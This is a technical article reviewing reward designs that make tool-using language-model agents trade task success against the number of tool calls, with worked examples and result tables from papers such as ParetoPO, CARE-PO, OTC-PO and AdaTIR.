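Suppose a designer could end up with any of three agents. The table shows each agent's score, which is its success rate minus λ times its average number of calls.

| Agent | Success | Score at λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.0375 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 calls | 60% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 5 calls | 66% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.473 | 0.41 |
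| 10 calls | 90% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

All three are on the Pareto front, which means that no other agent is at least as good on both success and cost and better on one. An agent that made 6 calls and succeeded 63% of the time would not be on the front, because the 5-call agent beats it on both.

The 5-call agent never has the highest score. It beats the 2-call agent only if the penalty for three extra calls is less than 6 percentage points of success, which requires λ below 0.02, and it beats the 10-call agent only if λ is above 0.048. As λ rises past 0.0375, the highest-scoring agent changes from the 10-call agent to the 2-call agent.

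*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to abandon fixed weights. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on whether anyone would want the 5-call agent.

### When a mixture is good enough

An operator could instead send a random three-eighths of requests to the 10-call agent and the rest to the 2-call agent. This mixture averages 5 calls per request, and its success rate is 0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 90%, or about 71%. The 5-call agent succeeds only 66% of the time, so it is no longer on the front once mixtures are allowed.

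Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general version for problems with finitely many states and actions. If policies can act at random, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for some positive weights. Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic. Language models normally sample their output, so the result that allows randomness is more relevant to them.

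At λ = 0.0375, the two outer agents and every mixture of them score exactly 0.525, so the reward doesn't favor any mixture over another. At any other value, a pure agent scores higher than any mixture. An operator who wants an average of 5 calls therefore can't get it by tuning λ, and has to train both outer agents and split requests between them.

Qiu and colleagues prefer an alternative called Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each objective. Suppose each call counts as 0.05. The 2-call agent falls 0.30 short of the best success rate, and the 10-call agent makes 8 more calls than the minimum, which counts as 0.40. The 5-call agent has shortfalls of 0.24 and 0.15, so it is chosen because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three. If agents can be mixed, a mixture is chosen instead, and changing the value of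 a call smoothly changes each agent's share. However, the shortfalls depend on averages, so a designer can't apply this formula to one trajectory at a time. The paper's algorithm has to keep adjusting the weights while it trains the policy.

Mixing is unacceptable when each run matters separately. If a deadline allows at most six calls per request, the mixture misses it on three requests in eight, and an agent that always makes five calls is the best of the three. In a similar three-option example in *AETDICE* (2026), applying a nonlinear score to the average outcome favours an equal mix of the two extremes, while applying it to each run favours the middle option. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) recommends scoring each run for critical uses such as cancer detection, and the average for repetitive ones such as investment.

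For a company that pays a monthly bill for millions of requests, the average usually matters most, so the objection to linear weights is weak. The company could probably also do better than a random split by sending the harder questions to the 10-call agent.

### Fixing a limit and learning the price

A designer may find it easier to name a limit than an exchange rate. The problem then becomes to maximise success while keeping the average number of calls at or below a budget B. The standard approach turns the limit back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier:

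success − λ × (calls − B)

The agent can't affect λ × B, so it trains on the familiar reward of success minus λ × calls. The difference is that λ changes during training. *LACONIC* (2026) uses this approach for a limit on average tokens. With β as the step size, the update for calls is

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (average calls − B))

Suppose the budget is 5 calls, λ is 0.020 and β is 0.002. If the latest batch averages 8 calls, λ rises by 0.002 × 3 to 0.026. If the next batch averages 4, λ falls to 0.024. λ rises when the average is over budget and falls when it is under, but it never goes below zero.

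*CLAUSE* (2025) applies this to agents that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, with separate multipliers for the size of the retrieved graph, latency and tokens. Under standard assumptions, the final multiplier equals the accuracy gained from one more unit of budget. In the three-agent example, mixtures gain 30 percentage points over 8 calls, so the multiplier at a budget of 5 is 0.0375. Raising the budget to 6 would therefore add 3.75 points.

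That is also the value of λ at which the two-call and ten-call agents earn the same reward. When λ is lower, training favours ten calls, so the agent exceeds its budget and λ rises; when λ is higher, training favours two calls and λ falls. The average over the whole run may meet the budget even if no single checkpoint does. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which trains customer-service agents under a budget for costs such as compensation, reports that standard updates often oscillate and overshoot. It uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. This can steady λ, but it doesn't give any particular mixture a higher reward.

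**Setting a minimum success rate.** The designer can instead minimise cost while keeping the error rate below a set limit. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a system in which one model either answers or passes the question to another at extra cost. The multiplier now weights errors instead of calls. Counting an error as 26.7 calls gives the same trade-off as counting a call as 0.0375 successes, so the two forms lead to the same agents. If no agent can meet the minimum, the multiplier grows without limit, as it would if the designer required 95% success from the three agents above.

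### An agent trained to keep to a stated budget

A limit on average resource use allows an agent to exceed its budget often, as long as its other runs use little. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, instead limit how often the agent exceeds its budget. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The prompt includes the budget, and the environment reports what remains after every turn. They trained each model on six budgets for one resource, such as turns or tokens.

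The reward that follows most directly from this limit, which the paper calls Rate, subtracts a price from any attempt that goes over budget. The price is learned separately for each budget:

price ← price + step × (share of attempts over budget − permitted share)

Suppose 10% of attempts may go over budget, the penalty for doing so is 0.30, and the step size is 0.5. If 40% of the attempts in a batch go over budget, the penalty rises by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15, to 0.45. A success over budget then earns 0.55, a failure over budget earns −0.45, and a success within budget still earns 1. Using a separate penalty for each budget prevents the agent from going over tight budgets too often and making up for it on generous ones. Keeping the penalty between 0 and 1 ensures that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. However, once the penalty reaches 1, it cannot rise further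 even if too many attempts still go over budget.

Under ordinary GRPO, the size of this penalty would cancel, as λ does, in groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. Lamb and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size doesn't cancel.

Even then, the learned penalty cancels out if every attempt in a group goes over budget, which can easily happen early in training. A second reward, Dual, therefore adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the overrun, up to 0.5, and caps the learned penalty at 0.5. The table compares several rewards by the share of tasks solved within budget. It shows how far each fell short of the best reward at each budget, averaged over eight experiments.

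| Reward | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dual: learned price plus growing penalty | 2.92 |
| Gate: 1 for a success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost: fixed charge from the first unit | 3.75 |
| Rate: learned price only | 7.46 |
| Linear-Mag: growing penalty only | 14.01 |

Dual did much better than either of its parts, but only 0.4 points better than Gate, which has no penalty weight to learn. Most comparisons used a single training seed, so a difference that small is weak evidence that Dual is better. Linear-Cost also did well without a learned weight. Its penalty is half the fraction of the budget used, so each turn lowers the reward by 0.05 with a budget of 10 turns and by 0.02 with a budget of 25. Scaling the penalty to the budget may provide much of the benefit expected from learning the weight.

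*CAPO* (2026) provides further evidence for adjustable multipliers, though it uses them to rewrite an agent's prompt instead of training the model. In its comparison, methods with fixed weights or penalties, including agents trained with GRPO, failed to stay within set limits across domains. Prompts met the limits when the multiplier for each limit was adjusted.

### ParetoPO: ranking trajectories without adding them up

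ParetoPO, the method of Li and colleagues, tries to avoid depending on one exchange rate. Each trajectory gets a score of 1 or 0 for the answer and a separate tool score:

tool score = exp(−0.7 × |calls − fewest calls|)

As in OTC-PO, the baseline is the fewest calls made in any successful attempt at the same question. An attempt that differs from this baseline by one call gets a tool score of 0.50, a difference of two gives 0.25, and a difference of three gives 0.12. Training has two stages.

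Stage 1 uses hypervolume to guide the choice of weights. Hypervolume measures how much of the success–cost plane a set of agents dominates. With zero success at 20 calls as the worst corner, the 2-call and 10-call agents together dominate an area of 13.8. Adding the 5-call agent raises the area to 14.1, even though no linear weight would select that agent.

ParetoPO evaluates the model on a validation set after each training step and computes how much area the new result adds. It averages this gain with the previous smoothed gain, so that one lucky result has less effect. The reward is then

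(0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(smoothed gain)) × (0.6 × answer score + 0.4 × tool score)

The factor in front is 0.5 when the smoothed gain is zero and rises towards 2 as the gain grows. It multiplies both scores, so their weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, although Li and colleagues say it implicitly changes the trade-off between the objectives. In the printed algorithm, the factor is the same for every trajectory in a training step, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. Unless the code computes a different factor for each trajectory, which the equation's notation would allow, this stage is equivalent to training on a fixed weighted sum.

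Li and colleagues also prove that Stage 1 eventually covers every point on the front that some linear weight can select. The proof assumes that training explores weights in all directions, so it doesn't apply when the weights are fixed at 0.6 and 0.4. It also doesn't cover points like the 5-call agent, which no linear weight can select.

**Stage 2: ranking by dominance.** After one pass through the training data, ParetoPO stops using the weighted sum as the main signal. One trajectory dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Trajectories that nothing else in the group dominates get rank 1. The method removes them, gives rank 2 to the undominated ones among the rest, and so on. The advantage is

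number of ranks − rank + 1 + 0.5 × (scaled score − 0.5)

The scaled score is the weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each rank. It can move a trajectory by at most 0.25 in either direction, so a trajectory in a lower rank never overtakes one in a higher rank.

**Cheap wrong answers.** Dominance treats success and economy as equals, so a wrong answer can be undominated if it is cheap enough. Suppose the record for the perfume question is two searches, and a new group contains only one right answer, which took five:

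| Searches | Answer | Tool score | Rank | Advantage | Relative to group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 0.12 | 1 | 2.25 | +0.75 |
| 2 | wrong | 1.00 | 1 | 1.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 | wrong | 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The wrong answer after two searches shares the top rank and scores above the group mean, so the update makes it more likely. A reward for correctness alone would have given it a negative advantage.

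ParetoPO has no rule against this, but two features limit the damage. The tool score falls when an attempt uses fewer tool calls than the record as well as when it uses more, so answering without any search doesn't get the maximum score unless a lucky guess has set the record to zero. The adjustment within a rank, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, also favours the right answer. If a group contains a right answer that matches the record, that answer has the maximum on both scores and dominates every wrong one. The problem is therefore worst on hard questions, where the agent rarely repeats its best result. Ranking only the correct trajectories and placing all failures below them would remove the problem.

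Being undominated is also a weak standard. An agent that makes no calls and is right 10% of the time can be on the Pareto front, because no other agent costs less.

Li and colleagues trained small models to solve math problems with Python and to answer questions with a search engine. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls.

| Test and model size | Correctness only | OTC-PO | ParetoPO |
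|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5 billion | 77.8% / 2.1 | 74.0% / 1.3 | 80.0% / 0.9 |
| MATH500, 7 billion | 82.2% / 2.2 | 81.0% / 1.5 | 84.6% / 1.2 |
| Natural Questions, 3 billion | 40.4% / 1.4 | 44.4% / 1.0 | 48.0% / 0.9 |
| HotpotQA, 7 billion | 34.1% / 2.1 | 36.6% / 1.0 | 45.2% / 0.9 |

ParetoPO was more accurate and cheaper in all four comparisons. Its 8.6-point gain over OTC-PO on HotpotQA, which has thousands of questions, is large, but some other gains rest on very few problems. For example, the improvement from 23.3% to 30.0% on the 2024 AIME competition amounts to two more right answers out of 30.

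Most of the benefit seems to come from the ranking. Replacing it with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0%. Removing the dynamic weighting lowered it to 79.1%, a difference of four or five problems out of 500, which is consistent with the weighting having little or no effect.

These tasks needed about one call, so they are a mild test of a method for trading success against cost. The results also don't show that ParetoPO finds agents that training on a weighted sum can't produce. The fronts in the paper plot checkpoints from different stages of training, and a user who wants a different balance still has to train again. The weights still matter, since changing them to 0.2 for the answer and 0.8 for tools cut the average number of calls to 0.6 and accuracy to 71.5%.

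### Weights that change as training proceeds

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts weights because a model learns to score well on some rewards sooner than others, and the small differences that then remain between attempts are mostly noise. It weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation in the current batch divided by the mean, so a reward on which all attempts score about the same gets little weight.

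On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. The rewards in those runs covered correctness and format but not cost.

If one of the rewards is a cost term, SAW could change the exchange rate substantially. Suppose an efficiency reward keeps a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its coefficient of variation is 0.5. When the agent succeeds half the time, the coefficient of variation for correctness is 1, and efficiency gets a third of the weight. Efficiency gets 60% of the weight at 90% success and 83% at 99%. Pressure to save calls would therefore rise as the agent improved, as it already does under GRPO. Designers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but this changes only where the weights start, and they would still shift toward efficiency as the agent improved.

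### CARE-PO: a budget for the task and a price for the user

λ combines how many calls a task needs with how much the user values success relative to cost. Ye and colleagues separate the two in CARE-PO, which determines the first before training and leaves part of the second to be set when the agent is in use.

Each training task comes with a successful trajectory from an existing collection. A judge model cuts this trajectory down to the essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the task's reference budget. The judge also lists the pieces of evidence the agent has to find in those steps. A separate prompt then checks that each step follows from the question or an earlier result and that the budget is realistic. Tasks stay in the pool only if the original trajectory used at least twice the budget, so that the agent has room to use fewer calls. The 300 training tasks had budgets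 of 3, 4 or 5 calls, while the original trajectories took 7 to 12.

The budget never changes during training, unlike the record that OTC-PO and ParetoPO use.

**The reward.** Cost is measured in budgets:

u = charged calls ÷ budget + (1 − share of the evidence found)

An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. Missing evidence also adds to the cost, so an agent can't look efficient by skipping the research. If a task has a budget of 4 and two pieces of evidence to find, a call that finds one adds 0.25 to the cost for the call and subtracts 0.5 for the evidence. Ye and colleagues keep only tasks whose budget is at least as large as the number of pieces of evidence, so a new call that finds evidence never raises the total cost.

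The reward multiplies a value for the result by an efficiency factor:

reward = value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

The value is 1 for a right answer. A wrong answer gets b times the share of evidence found, so an agent that fails after useful research gets partial credit. The efficiency factor is 1 when the agent uses exactly its budget, and it always stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

Partial credit could lift a failure above a success, so Ye and colleagues limit b. With λ as the 0.5 in the formula, a failure can earn at most b × (1 + λ), and a success always earns at least 1 − λ. Failures therefore stay below successes if

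b < (1 − λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

For λ = 0.5, the limit on b is 1/3, and the largest value in the experiments is 0.30. At that value, the best possible failure earns 0.45 and the worst possible success earns 0.50. As with other gated rewards, ranking every success above every failure doesn't stop an agent from giving up some successes so that others use fewer resources.

This design handles lucky guesses better than OTC-PO does. On the earlier yes-or-no question, one lucky guess made OTC-PO favour guessing over searching twice. With a CARE-PO budget of two calls, a correct guess without evidence counts as using the full budget and gets a reward of 1, while a wrong guess gets 0. Guesses are right 75% of the time, so guessing averages 0.75, while searching twice gets 1.

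**The effort tags.** The user can add a tag to the prompt asking for low or high effort, with a sentence explaining what it means. During training, 40% of attempts carry the low tag, 40% the high tag and 20% no tag. The tag changes γ, which sets how steeply the reward falls with each call: 1.5 for low effort, 1 without a tag and 0.67 for high effort. Near the budget, a call under the low tag costs 2.25 times as much as one under the high tag. The high tag also gives more partial credit. For a right answer with all the evidence on a task with a budget of 4, the rewards are:

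| Calls | Low effort | No tag | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Suppose the agent has found the evidence with 4 calls but has only a 60% chance of being right. Ignoring partial credit, two more calls are worthwhile if they raise that chance above about 72% under the high tag, or above 88% under the low tag.

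Ye and colleagues mix the tags within each GRPO group. If every attempt in a group had the same tag and succeeded, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel most of γ's effect, and the agent would learn nearly the same behaviour for both tags. In a mixed group, all attempts share one standard deviation, so a call under the low tag is still penalised more than one under the high tag.

The trained agent made fewer calls under the low tag than under the high tag on GAIA, at all three model sizes tested. ToolOrchestra's preference vector also lets users change the balance after training, but they have to set a weight for each tool and objective instead of the single word used in CARE-PO.

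The fixed budget depends on the judge model. Ye and colleagues point out that a wrong estimate changes only how strongly the reward favors fewer calls, because fewer calls always score higher when the answer and evidence are the same. But that strength is the exchange rate between success and cost. If a task needs 5 calls and the judge estimates 3, a right answer with all the evidence earns 0.71 instead of 1 without a tag, and the agent has more reason to stop early. The method also needs a successful trajectory and a checkable answer for every training task.

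An effort tag sets the penalty for each unit of resources an agent uses, whereas Lamb and colleagues give their agents a limit. Under a penalty, an agent can use more resources on a hard question and fewer on an easy one, which suits someone who pays for the total. A stated limit suits someone with a deadline, although Lamb and colleagues note that a strict one still needs a cutoff outside the model.

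## What these rewards do to tool use

Training with a cost term usually reduces tool calls, often by half or more. Accuracy tends to change too, so it is harder to tell whether the agent has improved. Researchers often combine the two in one score, but any such score depends on how much accuracy a saved tool call is taken to be worth.

### Scores that combine success and cost

Wang and colleagues introduced tool productivity, the number of right answers on a test divided by the number of tool calls. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with OTC-PO against one trained with ToRL, an earlier method that rewards only correctness. On the 2024 AIME competition, OTC-PO reduced accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0% and average calls from 2.2 to 1.1, which raised productivity by 71.7%.

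On the test's 30 problems, ToRL solved seven with about 66 tool calls, and OTC-PO solved six with about 33. A difference of one problem could easily be chance. If it is real, the extra 33 calls produced one more right answer, so they were worth making at any λ below about 0.03. Productivity does not depend on the user's λ. OTC-PO made about half as many calls, so it would have matched ToRL's productivity even if it had solved only 12% of the problems.

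Productivity stops being a useful measure as calls approach zero, and it is undefined for an agent that never calls a tool. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Fang and Sun's AdaTIR method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem and raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 92.8%. Productivity rose about 42-fold, mostly because it divides all the correct answers, including those reached without a call, by very few calls.

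Hypervolume avoids that problem but has an exchange rate too. For a single agent, Ye and colleagues compute it as

hypervolume = success rate × (1 − average calls ÷ call cap)

Here are their two 9-billion-parameter operating points on GAIA, where the cap was 20 calls:

| CARE-PO setting | Success | Calls | Right answers per 100 calls | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 | 11.6 | 0.330 |
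| High effort | 43.8% | 4.44 | 9.9 | 0.341 |

Productivity is higher at low effort, while hypervolume is higher at high effort. Going from low to high effort raises success by 3.9 percentage points per extra call. Near the low-effort point, an extra call must add more than 2.4 points to raise hypervolume and more than 11.6 points to raise productivity.

The hypervolume rate depends on the cap. With a cap of 100 calls, the same saved call would be worth only 0.4 points, even though the agent and its costs would be the same. Ye and colleagues checked caps of 30, 50 and 100, and one of their two settings still had the highest hypervolume at each model size. They base their main conclusions on success and calls separately, so readers can apply their own exchange rate.

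### Search and mathematics

For search, Wang and colleagues trained models on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and compared the models with their own reproduction of Search-R1, which rewards only correctness. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of searches.

| Model size and algorithm | Natural Questions, Search-R1 | Natural Questions, OTC-PO | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | HotpotQA, OTC-PO |
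|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 40.3% / 1.74 | 35.5% / 1.01 | 27.9% / 1.72 | 26.0% / 1.03 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4% / 1.43 | 44.4% / 1.01 | 31.2% / 1.80 | 36.5% / 1.39 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9% / 3.28 | 44.6% / 1.04 | 38.0% / 3.74 | 38.3% / 1.46 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9% / 1.70 | 44.4% / 0.99 | 34.1% / 2.11 | 36.6% / 1.01 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model shows the clearest saving. On Natural Questions, it made less than a third as many searches as its baseline, with almost the same accuracy. On all five question sets outside its training data, it beat the baseline by 0.5 to 3.7 points and made 1.1 to 1.9 searches per question, down from 3.3 to 4.3. The smaller PPO model lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions, but its productivity there rose by 51.3%.

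Accuracy rose in all four GRPO comparisons in the table. Results were less uniform outside the training data, where the 7-billion-parameter model improved on three question sets, stayed level on one and fell from 34.0% to 31.1% on another. Part of the gain may come from steadier training, since Wang and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO and report that their reward substantially delayed GRPO's collapse.

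The search experiments also changed the prompt. Search-R1's prompt allowed unlimited searches, while OTC-PO's told the model to search if it lacked knowledge and to "make every search call count", so some of the drop in search calls may come from the wording. The mathematics experiments kept the original prompt and still cut calls by 41% to 67%, so the reward has an effect of its own. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model stayed at 36.7% on the 2024 AIME with 0.7 calls instead of 2.1, and solved one fewer problem on the 2025 AIME.

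Average accuracy can stay similar while results on individual questions change. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model gave the same answer with fewer searches for 86.2% of questions. It newly answered 6.45% correctly and newly failed 6.92%.

AdaTIR (Fang and Sun) penalizes tool calls only on problems that the model often solves, so it should save the most calls on easy problems. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, fit that expectation. The baseline used GRPO with a correctness-only reward.

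| Test | Correctness only | AdaTIR | Reduction in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% / 2.02 | 37.1% / 1.45 | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% / 2.01 | 27.3% / 1.57 | 22% |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% / 1.44 | 72.3% / 1.02 | 29% |
| GSM8K | 91.0% / 0.83 | 92.8% / 0.02 | 98% |

Accuracy fell at both model sizes on AMC, an easier competition than AIME. The 3-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern as the other, except that its accuracy also fell slightly on AIME 2025.

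The saving almost disappeared when Fang and Sun applied the method to search. Average searches per question fell from 1.00 to 0.95, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. They point out that both models came from an early checkpoint and that factual questions need outside information more often than mathematics needs code. The baseline also already searched only about once per question, so the only way to reduce searches was to skip the search altogether.

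Fang and Sun also report that AdaTIR's productivity on AIME 2024 was more than 3.6 times OTC-PO's. However, they capped AdaTIR at one call per problem, while the OTC-PO figures come from a setting that allowed three. The ToRL baseline went from 10.6 right answers per 100 calls with a cap of three to 29.7 with a cap of one, so much of AdaTIR's advantage over OTC-PO may come from the lower cap.

*LightSearcher* reports 39.6% fewer searches, 48.6% less inference time and 21.2% lower token use than ReSearch, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, with comparable accuracy over four question sets. The paper says its penalty applies only to questions the model can answer unaided, but the printed formula penalizes any sufficiently accurate answer that took more searches than the recorded minimum.

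Besides the penalty, the system has a second component, a language model that compares good and bad trajectories every five training steps and writes advice. The advice goes into the training prompt with an example of a successful trajectory. Tests on HotpotQA separate the effects of the two components. F1 measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer.

| Training | F1 | Searches |
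|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Advice and examples only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Both | 54.1 | 1.62 |

On its own, LightSearcher's penalty halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by 2 points. The advice and examples in the prompts, rather than the penalty, were mostly responsible for keeping accuracy up. They also kept the penalty from cutting searches as far as it did alone.

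### CARE-PO on GAIA

GAIA is a harder test of whether an agent can limit its tool calls, because its tasks mix web search, page retrieval, code and files, and an untrained model makes eight to eleven calls on each. Ye and colleagues ran every agent three times on the 165 validation questions. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls.

| Agent | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
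|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% / 8.27 | 40.2% / 8.26 | 51.3% / 10.66 |
| OTC-PO | 28.1% / 4.14 | 40.6% / 5.01 | 52.1% / 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% / 5.01 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 57.4% / 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% / 7.60 | 43.8% / 4.44 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

Five of the six CARE-PO results show a higher success rate and fewer tool calls than the untrained model. The sixth, low effort at 9 billion parameters, has about the same success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, however, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both effort settings.

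OTC-PO also roughly halved the number of tool calls without lowering success. The comparison between the two methods uses Ye and colleagues' own version of OTC-PO. At 27 billion parameters, they had to use an earlier checkpoint because the run later collapsed.

The gains in success are harder to attribute to the cost term. The table has no agent trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone, and such training often raises success by itself. CARE-PO also adds a known successful trajectory to each training group, so the agent can learn from demonstrations as well as from its own attempts.

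The extra calls under the high-effort tag raised the success rate only at 9 billion parameters. At 4 billion, high effort used 2.6 more calls per question for the same success rate, and at 27 billion it did worse than low effort. Users who select high effort may therefore pay more without getting better answers.

Instructions without training achieved much less. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's calls rose slightly to 8.50 and its success rate fell to 35.4%. With the low-effort tag, it made 7.01 calls and succeeded on 37.0% of questions.

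At 9 billion parameters, low effort also cut the number of tokens the model wrote by 45% and the number it processed by 67%. Processed tokens fell more because the model rereads the transcript at every turn.

### Which calls disappear

Before any training, Ye and colleagues used a judge model to review 221 GAIA trajectories for removable calls, meaning calls that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbor. Of these trajectories, 183 (82.8%) had at least one removable call, and those averaged 5.7 each. The problem was about as common at 27 billion parameters (80.2%) as at 9 billion (85.7%).

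The judge sorted the waste into three kinds, and one trajectory could contain several:

| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new and useful | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Side searches after ignoring a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common kind of waste was associated with the fewest errors. A hard question can lead to both repeated calls and a wrong answer, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that repeating a call causes the error.

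After training, the judge labelled every call made by the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and by the two CARE-PO settings. The low-effort setting cut 4.84 calls per question. Of those, 58% were repeats, 20% returned nothing new and 21% were necessary.

The judge had classed 61% of the untrained model's calls as removable, which leaves about 3.2 necessary calls per question. The low-effort agent made about one fewer necessary call. Training thus removed roughly three quarters of the removable calls and almost a third of the necessary ones. Success on GAIA hardly changed, so some of those necessary calls may have been needed only for longer solutions that the agent no longer used.

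These shares depend on how the judge labels each call. Ye and colleagues compared its labels with a fixed rule that flags calls with nearly the same arguments and results as an earlier call, and the judge marked 96.9% of the flagged calls as repeats. This is good evidence that the judge recognises repetition, but little evidence that it can make the harder distinction between necessary and uninformative calls.

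**Runs that had hit the 20-call cap accounted for 58.5% of the calls saved.** The untrained model hit the cap on 15.6% of questions and almost always got them wrong. Low effort reduced that share to 1.4%. Many of the capped runs had ended in a loop of nearly identical calls. Such loops, including those in runs that stayed under the cap, account for a third of the calls saved. A simple program that stops an agent after three near-identical calls might achieve some of this saving without training, but Ye and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

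Some of the remaining saving came from questions the agent still answered correctly. On the 37 questions that both the untrained model and the low-effort agent answered correctly in every run, calls fell by 57.5%. The low-effort agent still made more calls on harder questions, but the increase was smaller, at about 0.22 extra calls for each extra call the untrained model made.

CARE-PO's penalty for missing evidence mainly reduced tool calls on wrong answers. Without it, average calls rose from 3.97 to 4.90 on wrong answers and stayed at 2.61 on correct ones. A reward that applies its penalty only to correct answers could not directly produce that effect.

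LightSearcher seems to cut searches less selectively on MuSiQue, a set of questions built by chaining simpler ones. It averaged 1.34 searches on the questions it got right and 1.26 on those it got wrong, compared with 2.39 on wrong answers for ReSearch. Chained questions often need more than one lookup, so the model may have stopped before it had the evidence. The paper instead presents the low count on wrong answers as the model sensibly limiting its effort on very hard questions.

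### Does making fewer calls improve reasoning?

Beyond claiming that their agent is cheaper, Wang and colleagues argue that a model which can call tools freely relies on them instead of developing its own reasoning, which they call cognitive offloading, and that minimising calls maximises its internal reasoning. Their main evidence is a set of example transcripts and the fact that accuracy held up or rose with fewer calls.

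For search, a simpler explanation is that the model memorized the answers during training. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model searched only 0.43 times per question on TriviaQA and answered 59.7% correctly. Most trivia questions ask for a fact, and a model that answers without searching has usually recalled it instead of working it out. Recall avoids searches, but it works only for facts that appeared in the training data and haven't changed since.

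Mathematics is a better test because a model can often work out an answer in text. Fang and Sun switched off the Python tool and found that AdaTIR beat the baseline rewarded only for correctness by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so that training alone doesn't explain the lead.

The lead could still have two sources. AdaTIR spent more of its training solving problems in text, so it may have become better at doing so. The baseline had trained with Python, and when it tried to run code, it received a message that its call budget was exhausted. These wasted attempts may have lowered its score even if it reasoned just as well. Comparing both with a model trained without tools from the start would help separate these explanations.

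A model can also improve at working without tools when nothing penalizes tool use. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter image model a zoom tool and a code runner. They first trained three versions on demonstrations with different numbers of tool calls, then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers.

| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Attempts that used a tool, before and after | Accuracy with tools off, before and after |
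|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.7% → 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 62.1% → 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 63.5% → 68.9% |

All three versions improved with their tools switched off. The version that came to use tools more gained 8.0 points, while the one that almost abandoned them gained 5.4. Better accuracy without tools is therefore weak evidence that a penalty on calls improved reasoning, unless the comparison includes a model trained without the penalty, as Fang and Sun's does.

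Hu and colleagues explain the changes in tool use with an idealized model of training. If I is the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of the others, then

rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Tool use grows when attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and shrinks when they succeed less often. The version trained on long demonstrations began with 43.5% accuracy with tools available and 63.5% without them, so rewarding correctness alone was enough to discourage calls. Hu and colleagues suggest that its demonstrations contained too little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens, compared with 623 in the one-call demonstrations.

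An agent might also make fewer tool calls by doing the work itself in longer reasoning. In one of Fang and Sun's examples, the baseline calls a symbolic solver, gets an error and ends with a wrong answer, while AdaTIR does the algebra line by line. Their main comparison gives accuracy and calls but not tokens, so it doesn't show whether the text became longer overall. On GAIA, however, the low-effort agent wrote 45% less text in total, and Wang and colleagues also saw shorter responses in their search experiments.

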